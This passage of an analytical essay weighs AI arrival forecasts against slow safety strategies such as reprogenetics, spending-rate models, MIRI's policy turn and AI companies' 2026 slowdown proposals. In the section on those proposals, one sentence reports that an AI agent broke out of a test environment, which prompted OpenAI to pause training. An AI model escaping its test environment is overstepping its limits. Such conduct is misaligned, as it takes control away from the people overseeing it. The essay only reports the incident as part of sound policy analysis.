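1.4 × (22.5 + 25 + 20) = 94.5

Starting at once scores 90 and the two-year degree scores 63, so starting at once is better. Halving the length of the course reverses the result, provided the shorter course gives a boost of more than a third.

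The assumption that a person's impact is the same every year favours an immediate start. Newcomers to policy usually have little influence at first. If they have half their normal impact in their first two years of work, starting at once scores 67.5 and the two-year degree about 54. If the degree lets graduates start at full impact, it scores 63, which is close to the score for starting at once. An experienced official gives up far more impact than a newcomer by leaving for two years, which fits Delaney's suggestion that people in key government roles should focus on very short timelines.

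Someone could also work through 2027 and 2028 and take the degree afterwards. With the leverage weights, a two-year degree begun in 2029 gives a total of 90.5, practically the same as never taking one. A one-year degree in 2029 gives about 99, the highest total of these options, because the student works during the most heavily weighted period and still has seven years to use the qualification. Levin is on a four-year leave from his own master's, though he says he probably won't go back.

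## Deciding when to start and whether to delay the deadline

### The argument for waiting

The student in the last example does best by working first and studying later. Many people reason the same way about slow strategies in general. If AI arrives soon, only fast work can help, and if it arrives late, people can start the slow work once the early danger has passed. Expecting AI too early is also an easier mistake to correct than expecting it too late. Someone who wrongly prepares for 2028 can make a new plan in 2029, but someone who wrongly prepares for 2045 has no chance to make another.

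The argument leaves out the deadlines in between. Suppose a project takes six years. If it starts in January 2027, it will be ready in January 2033, and Kokotajlo's March forecast gives it a 37% chance of finishing in time. If it starts four years later, the chance is 24%. The 13-point difference is the probability he gives to AI arriving between the two finishing dates. Under Benson-Tilsen's formula for the gain from starting sooner, the loss from waiting is that probability multiplied by the value of finishing in time.

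Delaying a project loses nothing if AI has no chance of arriving between the original finishing date and the new one. If AI were certain to arrive in either 2029 or 2060, for example, a ten-year project could start at any time before 2050 without losing anything. Real forecasts have no such gap, but their hazard rates do fall eventually. Waiting a year reduces a project's expected value by a share equal to the hazard rate around its finishing date. On Ord's forecast, that share is 6% or 7% for a project due in 2036 and probably less than 2% for one due in 2066. The slowest projects may therefore lose the smallest share of their value when postponed.

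The project also has to survive the wait. A commenter on Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project points out that a movement might disband or its members might lose interest in the meantime.

Some people would rather wait for better AI tools. Suppose a project needs ten years of work at today's pace, and new tools will double that pace two years from now. A team that starts today does two years of work before the tools arrive and the remaining eight in four, so it finishes after six years. A team that waits for the tools finishes after seven years but works for only five of them, which saves a year of salaries. The waiting team can't finish first, because even if the other team's early work turned out to be useless, both would finish after seven years.

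### Stages that money can't compress

Some work takes years no matter how much money arrives at the end, because each stage builds on the one before. Ord calls this serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may also need a long series of stages. Starting early also avoids the diminishing returns of having many people work in parallel.

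A research programme might have ten consecutive stages, each of which keeps five people busy for a year. A funder who waits eight years and then hires 25 people for two years pays for the same 50 person-years, but the programme completes only two stages.

Ord is less certain of this effect than of any other in his essay. He thinks it would be a mistake to save all research labour for the final year, but he doesn't know how many years ahead the research has to start. The examples he found in the business literature covered a couple of years at most. Starting early also increases the risk of working on the wrong problem.

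These doubts weaken the case for starting some research immediately. Benson-Tilsen's model has ten successive stages, far more than any of Ord's business examples. If half of those stages could run in parallel, a late start would matter much less. The doubts don't apply to reprogenetics once the laboratory work is complete, because more money can't speed up the time children take to grow up.

Compounding growth is also hard to fit into less time. A movement that grows by 25% a year and starts four years late will be 59% smaller than if it had started on time, for as long as that growth lasts. A large donation at the end could pay for publicity, but it couldn't quickly replace the missing members or their experience.

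### What waiting would teach

A planner who waits might learn whether AI is coming soon, and so avoid funding a slow project that could not finish in time. Ord doubts that this will work, arguing in his essay for Forethought that the uncertainty will probably last until AI arrives.

Calculations support him, since they suggest that two years of waiting would leave a planner almost as unsure as before. Ord's figures gave a 94% probability that 2027 would pass and nothing would happen, and the November forecast, corrected for a possible slowdown, gave 65%. If 2027 does pass that way, a planner who trusted Ord and the November forecasters equally would move only from 50–50 to about 59–41 in Ord's favour. Kokotajlo's March figures also leave the timing uncertain. If AI hasn't matched top experts by January 2029, they imply a 49% chance that it will do so in the following four years, an 18% chance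 for the four years after that and a 33% chance that it will take longer.

Waiting could still pay if the money had a good emergency use. Suppose the six-year project is worth 10 units if it finishes in time. Starting in January 2027 is worth 3.7 units. Starting in January 2029 is worth about 3.05, but there is a 28% chance that AI arrives first, and the money would then still be in the bank. Waiting is better only if emergency spending would be worth more than 2.3 units:

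(3.7 − 3.05) ÷ 0.28 ≈ 2.3

The funder would also have to recognise the emergency in time and find something useful to buy.

Starting small is often the best choice. If the first two years of the project cost only a tenth of its budget, the funder can begin at once and keep the other nine tenths in reserve. With emergency spending worth 2.3 units, this plan is worth about 4.3, compared with 3.7 for either committing all the money or waiting. The funder also learns things it couldn't learn by waiting. The commenter on Ord's essay recommends trying some research, seeing how it goes and then deciding what to do next. For reprogenetics, the epigenomic problem is an obvious place to begin, since nobody can say how long the rest will take until somebody makes progress on it.

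### When to spend money

Money that a funder doesn't spend can grow. A pound invested at 8.5% a year becomes £1.085, but it is useless if the deadline comes first. If a pound buys the same amount of safety whenever people spend it, saving for another year is worthwhile when:

*(1 + growth rate) × (1 − hazard rate) > 1*

With 8.5% growth, saving and spending are equally good at a hazard of about 7.8% a year. Ord's forecast stays below that, which favours saving, while Kokotajlo's is above it for the next ten years, which favours spending.

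But a field can absorb only so much money in a year, so each extra pound spent that year buys less progress. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this effect by assuming that doubling a year's research spending raises that year's progress by only 23%. At that rate, spending £10 million in one year produces about twice as much progress as spending £1 million in one year, while spreading the £10 million evenly over ten years produces ten times as much.

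Their model has a single funder with $4 billion for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research, some on influence over AI developers and governments, and invests the rest. The aim is to maximise the chance that AGI goes well:

*sum over t of P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(success if it arrives then) × discount for other dangers*

The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as the funder builds up research and influence. In the medium case, it would be 10% if AGI arrived immediately. The discount rate is 2% a year. Money grows by 20% a year at first because Cook and Corlouer expect new donors to keep joining for a while, and growth gradually slows towards 8.5%. Research loses about 3% of its value each year. Influence loses half its value in under three years, and competition makes influence steadily more expensive to buy.

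The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. (Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for two of the hard cases.)

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Actual spending was at most 3% a year. At medium difficulty, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% relative to spending a constant 4% a year if the median was 2030, and by 12% if it was 2050. In the hard case with a median of 2050, the improvement was under 2%.

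In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is coming soon, but it is a reason to save if AGI is coming late, because the funder needs a larger sum to reach the steep part of the curve. When AGI will probably come early, saving for a late arrival is rarely the best choice in the model. It is best only if success is very unlikely now, a few more decades of preparation would help a great deal, and other dangers are small.

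Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a warning from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. If the warning came six months ahead and the funder could spend 10% of the money in that time, the value of the best plan rose by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. Surprisingly, the possibility of a warning also made it better to spend more before it came.

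These results are less reliable than they look. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". When he later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all of them, the best constant spending rate was only 4% to 6% a year. The best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are still higher than what people were spending, but far below the 35% at the top of the table. The model also leaves out safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

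The model's schedule is also too late for slow strategies, because money in the model turns into research and influence immediately. Someone who funds a project with a ten-year lead time has to spend the money ten years before the results are needed.

The inputs date from October 2022. More than half of the $32 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as effective altruist wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2040 for AGI, which was 18 years away. Ord's median of 2038 is now only 12 years away, between the first two columns of the table. Kokotajlo's March median of 2030 is four years away, closer than any in the model. Both men would now need a higher rate than the table gives for the same calendar year, unless they think the problem is hard enough to be worth saving for.

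### Finishing sooner or delaying the deadline

Cook and Corlouer assumed that a funder can't change the date of AGI, and they expected that people could do little to postpone an early arrival. If people can postpone it, a funder can also help slow strategies by delaying AGI.

Benson-Tilsen considers the case where present researchers can't solve alignment in time but enhanced people could. He argues that having the enhanced people a year sooner would then be almost as valuable as having AGI a year later, because only the gap between the finishing date and the deadline matters. On Kokotajlo's figures, a project due in January 2033 has a 37% chance of finishing in time. The chance would rise to 72% if the project could finish four years sooner, or if AI arrived four years later than Kokotajlo expects.

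The two are no longer equal when several slow strategies might work. Suppose there are five, each due in 20 years and each with a 20% chance of working, and that any one of them would be enough. With a hazard of 5% a year, the chance that the deadline falls in the final year before they are due is 1.9%. Speeding up one strategy by a year helps only if that strategy works:

0.019 × 0.20 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

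Delaying the deadline by a year helps if any of the five works, which has a 67% probability:

0.019 × 0.67 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Delaying AGI also helps strategies that nobody has thought of yet, and it protects a planner who has backed the wrong one. But it may be much harder to achieve than faster research. A few laboratories and one generous donor might shorten the research for reprogenetics by a year, while postponing AGI by a year would probably need the cooperation of several companies and at least two governments.

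Delay is worth little by itself. If nobody uses the extra time, the danger at the end will be just as great.

### What delay costs

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the benefits of delaying superintelligence with the other dangers that continue in the meantime. Its author guesses that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. By the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters together add about 0.003 percentage points a year. If those were the only other dangers, each year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

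The strongest reason to hurry is the danger from other new technologies, especially synthetic biology, which an aligned superintelligence might help to control. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30 over the century, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if a year of research lowered the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points, delay would still reduce the total risk.

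The case for delaying the deadline by a year depends on the extra year doing some good. If ordinary alignment research is nearly hopeless, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, almost all of the benefit comes from slow strategies that are already under way.

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, about 80 million people alive today. So even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

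The time gained from a pause can also shrink after the pause ends. If companies go on buying chips and collecting ideas during a one-year pause, progress may be faster afterwards. Two years at one and a half times the normal pace would make up for the entire lost year. A strategy that would be ready within those two years would still gain some time from the pause, but one that would be ready later would gain none.

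### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has spent most of its history on technical work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, and around 2003 it turned to making such AI safe. By the end of 2020, its leaders had concluded that their latest research programme had largely failed. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI now prioritises policy and public communication over research.

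Bourgon thinks alignment research is very unlikely to succeed before someone builds AI smarter than people. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. He therefore thinks research needs policy to give it more time. He admits that policy work is also very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knows of looks worse to him. He became more hopeful about policy in 2023, when politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than he had expected.

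MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's newsletter, the halt should last long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares hope people will use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. If governments won't agree to a halt, MIRI's next choice is an "off switch", meaning the laws and technology they would need to impose a halt later.

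One MIRI staff member disagreed, writing that research was still the institute's greater strength over the medium to long term. For the next one to three years, the staff member expected to achieve more by influencing AI companies and building scientific agreement than by hoping for regulation. A commenter was harsher, arguing that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical work.

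Another commenter asked whether research on copying human minds into computers should wait for the halt. It can wait if the halt will last indefinitely. But if the halt lasts ten years and the research takes fifteen, the research must start five years before the halt to finish by the time it ends. Anyone who expects a fragile agreement therefore has a reason to begin slow work before the agreement exists.

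### The companies' proposals to slow down

In 2026, AI companies began asking for limits on themselves. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That month, Amodei also called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

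On 30 November, both companies went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with a company having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out principles for legislation, including a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

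How much a wait delays the deadline depends on how quickly one model follows another. If a new model takes four months and a dangerous one is three generations away, a 14-day wait per generation adds six weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds six to nine months. The actual delay may be shorter, since older models can go on helping during the wait. But the same rule would matter much more if AI could build its successor in two weeks. A 14-day wait would then halve the pace, and a 90-day wait would cut it to about a seventh.

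If one company pauses alone, it delays the deadline only until a rival catches up. If the leader stops for a year and its nearest rival is three months behind and keeps going, the deadline moves by about three months. OpenAI gives this as a reason for shared rules. In September, after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says set it back against its competitors. The rules would also have to cover companies in China. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues that a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible.

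A limit also has to restrain the abilities that make AI dangerous. Pachocki suggested basing limits partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan (2026) replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay under the limit while making its models much more capable.

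Limits on AI need someone to check that companies obey them and to penalise those that don't. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI names neither an inspector nor a penalty, and doesn't say where the first limit should be. Anthropic offers more on inspection. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it publishes figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it uses its computers, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. But this arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it if it became expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate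 itself at all.

Even a slowdown that met all these conditions might be too short to matter for slow strategies. On Kokotajlo's figures, six extra weeks would raise the chance for a project due in January 2033 from 37% to about 38%, while four extra years would raise it to 72%. Reprogenetics, with a lead time of about 28 years, would gain almost nothing from a few months and would need something closer to the long halt that MIRI wants.

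## Dividing effort between fast and slow strategies

A funder who accepts that some slow strategies are worth paying for must still decide what share of the money to give them. Benson-Tilsen argues that funders as a group will get this badly wrong even if they all hold the same correct view of when AGI will arrive.

### The shared list

Suppose ten funders have £10 million each, and all correctly think that AGI is 90% likely to come early. Each ranks the available projects and funds the top few. Their rankings are nearly identical, with projects that help within ten years at the top, so those projects receive the whole £100 million and a project that would help in 30 years gets nothing. None of the funders has considered what another pound would achieve once the other nine have spent theirs.

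The shortage can then sustain itself. People don't design slow projects if they expect no one to fund them, and funders who see few good slow proposals don't think they are missing much. Benson-Tilsen adds that the shared forecast may be wrong, since many people adopt it by deferring to each other. In the *FAQ* he writes that human intelligence amplification has far too little money and talent, which gives anyone who ignores the consensus a chance to do an unusual amount of good.

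His argument assumes that funders don't notice when the best fast projects have enough money. Many grantmakers ask how much more a project could use, and once the fast projects have enough, money should go to projects further down the list. But a popular field can keep taking in money for a long time while each extra pound does less, and it may never seem to have enough.

### The best split

If returns are roughly logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt argued for problems of unknown difficulty, we can work out how the ten funders should divide their money. Suppose fast work helps only if AI comes early, slow work helps only if it comes late, and success is equally valuable in both cases. With *F* spent on fast work and *S* on slow work, the funders want to make this as large as possible:

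*0.9 × ln(F) + 0.1 × ln(S)*

An extra pound of fast work adds 0.9 ÷ *F*, and an extra pound of slow work adds 0.1 ÷ *S*. Whenever one of these is larger, moving a pound towards it helps, so the best split makes them equal:

*0.9 ÷ F = 0.1 ÷ S, so F = 9 × S*

Fast work should get £90 million and slow work £10 million. If slow work had only £1 million, the next pound would do 11 times as much good there as in fast work.

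The loss to fast work is small. Suppose each problem needs somewhere between 100 and a million researcher-years, as in the earlier example, and the funders can pay for 10,000. Spending everything on fast work gives a 50% chance of success if AI comes early and none if it comes late, or 45% overall. Moving a tenth of the money to slow work lowers the first chance to 48.9% and raises the second to 25%:

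(0.9 × 48.9%) + (0.1 × 25%) ≈ 46.5%

If the funders have fewer than about 2,600 researcher-years to divide, they would do better to put everything into fast work, because a tenth of the total would barely get slow work started.

The answer also depends on how much is at stake in each scenario and on whether fast work is still useful if AI comes late:

| Change to the example | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
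| None | 90% | 10% |
| Success is worth 1.5 times as much if AI comes late | 86% | 14% |
| Success is worth 5 times as much if AI comes late | 64% | 36% |
| Fast work also solves a separate, equally important problem if AI comes late | 91% | 9% |
| £1 of fast work can replace 5p of slow work if AI comes late | 95% | 5% |
| £1 of fast work can replace 10p or more of slow work | 100% | 0% |

The factor of 1.5, the top of MacAskill and Taylor's range for medium timelines, moves the split by only four percentage points.

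Whether fast work can replace slow work matters far more. If £1 of fast work can replace 10p of slow work, then £100 million of fast work already replaces £10 million of slow work, which is all that slow work would otherwise have received. Fast work can replace some slow strategies more easily than others. Research on today's models might replace part of a long programme of foundational research, but it can't replace a generation of unusually able people.

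The split between fast and slow strategies applies to all the money people will spend before the deadline, including money that hasn't arrived yet. If many new donors would arrive before a late deadline, today's funders can leave some slow work to them. But this won't work for a project whose stages take 20 years, no matter how much money arrives in the last five.

### Looking at what others fund

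A donor with £1 million who agrees with the forecast should give it all to whichever kind of work has less than its best share of total funding, rather than give £900,000 to fast work and £100,000 to slow work. If everyone else has spent £99 million on fast work and nothing on slow work, the donor should give the whole million to slow work, which would still have less than its best share. If slow work already had £20 million, the donor should give everything to fast work. The same applies to a worker choosing between projects.

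However, other funders may react. Suppose a large funder has £90 million and wants 90% of all the money to go to fast work, while a small donor has £10 million and would prefer an even split. If the small donor gives everything to slow work, the large funder puts all its money into fast work, and the split is £90 million to £10 million. If the small donor gives everything to fast work instead, the large funder pays for the slow work itself, and the split is the same. The small donor can change the outcome only by giving slow work more than the £10 million the large funder wanted it to have.

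Philip Trammell, an economist who studied these problems at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, commented on Cook and Corlouer's spending model. He wrote that a funder who controls the entire AI safety budget, and whose choices don't affect anyone else's, can treat the choice of schedule as an optimisation problem. A funder who controls only part of the budget is in a strategic game with the others, and the mathematics soon becomes unmanageable as the model gets more realistic. Cook called this a fair point but thought a single funder was a good enough approximation, because people working on AI risk share a goal. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* similarly treats all donors to AI safety research as if they decided together.

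A shared goal isn't enough, though, if funders disagree about when AI will arrive. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell studies funders who want the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient ones also benefit from moving first, because they can use up their money early and leave the later spending to others. The smaller a patient funder's share of the money, the more it gains, in relative terms, from acting on its own patience. By analogy, a small donor who expects AI late should probably fund only slow strategies. The analogy is loose, because Trammell's patient funders save their money, while someone backing a 20-year project has to spend it now.

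Trammell also found an error in how Cook and Corlouer's model values money spent after a "fire alarm". The result depends on whether the user enters sums in dollars or in millions of dollars, which should make no difference. He thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable, and Cook later wrote that he had not recomputed the results with a corrected method. The gains of 36% and 56% from a warning therefore deserve little weight. This error doesn't affect the main spending rates, which assume no spending after the alarm, but Trammell listed other errors.

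Funders whose best choices depend on one another can also have reasons to keep their plans quiet. If a large funder announces that it will rescue any good slow project, smaller donors may leave slow projects to it. If it says nothing, they may fund these projects themselves, or everyone may wait for someone else while a project loses a year. Conditional promises are one way to avoid this problem. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together, if others gave $10 million too. Benson-Tilsen is now one of the platform's 15 evaluators, so at least one of them is likely to argue for slow work.

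### How money and people are divided now

Nobody seems to have measured how effort is split between fast and slow strategies, and Delaney suggests measuring it. Funders usually sort their grants by subject, which makes it hard to tell how long a project takes to help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn set up and mostly pays for, gave about $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) shows that 86% went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, with the rest spread over causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. The AI share could include both a two-month investigation and a five-year PhD.

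Manifund lists expected 2026 totals for 13 funders, which add up to about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, which spent $168 million on AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to spend over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). One of its teams plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams work by subject and hedge across possible dates. Emily Oehlsen, who leads this grantmaking, thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI comes late. Some of it looks fairly slow, such as $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

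The shared-list argument is weaker than it was in 2023 because so much of the money now comes from one organisation. A funder that provides half the total can see most of the gaps and fill them without anyone else's agreement. But if its staff underrate slow work, no other funder is large enough to make up for it.

The slowest strategies seem to get very little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2–4 million in 2026 for human self-enhancement and empowerment. *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* suggests using it for reprogenetics, among other things. Even if the fund spent all of it on intelligence amplification, that would be about 0.2% of the $1.85 billion. Under the simple rule, if the stakes are equal, that share suits a scenario with a probability of 1 in 500. The true share is probably higher, because private investors and medical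 research funders may pay for some of the same science.

The division of labour looks similar. In September 2025, roughly 620 people worked at organisations devoted to technical AI safety. Only about eight worked at groups specialising in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how intelligent agents reason and choose, which is among the slowest kinds of safety research. MIRI had employed about ten more before it turned to policy. These counts leave out many academics and Chinese researchers, and some people at other organisations also do foundational work.

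### The dispute over the balance

Ord thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early AI. But he suspects that people already working on the risk may have gone beyond hedging against early AI to betting on it. He hears many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones, though he admits that the full range of work is hard to know. Pleas are weak evidence of how effort is divided, since people may plead hardest for whatever they think is missing.

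One of Greenblatt's reasons for wanting most people to aim at early scenarios is that the work transfers well. In his view, preparations for early AI usually remain useful if AI comes late, while preparations for late AI are less useful if it comes early. We can test how far this goes by extending the earlier calculation. Let *p* be the probability that AI comes too early for slow work, and *a* the amount of slow work that one unit of fast work can replace if AI comes late. The best share for fast work, up to a maximum of 100%, is:

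*p ÷ (1 − a)*

For work that takes five years to help, *p* is about 20% on Ord's forecast and 50% on Greenblatt's, which gives:

| Slow work that one unit of fast work replaces | Fast share, Ord's forecast | Fast share, Greenblatt's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

On Greenblatt's forecast, most effort should go to fast work if it transfers at all. On Ord's, most effort should go to fast work only if it replaces more than 0.6 units. So Greenblatt and Ord could agree on how much fast work transfers and still recommend different balances. These figures leave out Greenblatt's other reasons for thinking that early scenarios have more leverage. Including those reasons would raise the fast share on both forecasts.

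Greenblatt offers little evidence for how well fast work transfers, and Ord's essay gives reasons to expect it to transfer less well. Nine years before he wrote it, large language models didn't exist. By 2035 the leading companies may be different, China may be ahead in chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A safety method designed for one company's current models could be useless by then, although the people who developed it would still have their skills.

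A commenter on Ord's essay thought the community was hedging badly against early AI because too many people were working on alignment and too few on delaying AI. The commenter had seen almost no research on how to solve other problems if AI came soon, and thought a pause was the best answer. Now that AI companies and many of their employees are asking for limits too, delay is less neglected than it was in March, and another campaigner might add less than another alignment researcher.

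### Who should do which

People with the same forecast don't all need to divide their time the same way. Suppose an experienced researcher can do 10 units of either fast or slow work in a year, while a student can do 1 unit of fast work or 10 units of slow work. If both divide their time equally, they produce 5.5 units of fast work and 10 of slow work. If the researcher does only fast work and the student only slow work, they produce 10 of each.

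Delaney recommends this kind of specialisation by career stage. Many people who work on AI safety are still junior, so they will have more influence if AI comes late. He also matches types of work to timelines. Governance work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and US government policy matters on nearly all of them. Policy in China and in middle powers matters more on medium and long ones. Benson-Tilsen gives similar advice to the many people who couldn't help if AGI came within five years. He thinks they should work on something that would help in 20 or 50 years instead of worrying about the next five.

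Ord says people who aim late should also work differently. They can consider approaches that wouldn't succeed in today's politics, and they have less reason to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments. They can also spend less time following the daily news about AI.

But career stage is a crude guide. If all experienced people aim early, nobody with enough standing will be left to found a new field or train the students who aim late. Ord was already an established philosopher when he wrote *The Precipice*, and a school pupil couldn't have written it. A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a more precise method: listing specific projects, rating each one's leverage as high, medium or low for various AI arrival dates, and comparing the ratings with what people are already doing. Projects that rate highly for every date would suit people who are very unsure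 when AI will arrive.

### Writing a plan for each date

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, proposed a procedure for individuals in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). He had noticed newcomers dropping everything to work on projects for short timelines, even when they had too little experience to contribute much. He asks them to write down:

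1. The probability that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. The plan they would follow if they were certain of each date.
3. How much each plan would lower the risk.

They then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest result.

Someone starting now could use 2030, 2035 and 2045, which are about as far ahead as Kidd's dates were. Suppose a graduate gives these dates probabilities of 25%, 40% and 35%, and scores three plans in every scenario, using invented units of impact:

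| Plan | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2045 | Kidd's product | Average over all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a safety project now | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.85 |
| Take a PhD | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2.0 | 4.45 |
| Found a research field | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Kidd's product favours founding a field, because it counts each plan only in its intended scenario. The average favours the PhD, which is also useful if AGI comes in 2045. Kidd partly allows for this by suggesting that people blend their plans, and that risk-averse people choose a plan that helps in several scenarios. Filling in the whole table avoids the problem and takes only a few more minutes.

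The scores are harder to get right. One commenter on Kidd's essay thinks people overestimate how long they need to train, because a few newcomers have made useful contributions within a year and some respected senior researchers have only a few years' experience. If the graduate could do twice as much as expected without a PhD, joining a project now would average 5.7 and become the best plan.

Another commenter warned that if everyone followed the procedure and took a PhD, the field would produce less research in the meantime. Graduates with similar skills and forecasts will fill in similar tables, so they can repeat the funders' mistake with their careers. Kidd asks readers to consider what would happen if everyone used his method, which in practice means lowering a plan's score if many similar people are likely to choose it.

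Another objection is that someone who plans as if they were certain of the date has no reason to include anything that would test the forecast or their own abilities. Kidd tells people to revisit their plans often, but doing so helps little if they have learned nothing new. A three-month research internship might score poorly on impact in every column, yet the graduate could learn from it whether to start a five-year PhD.
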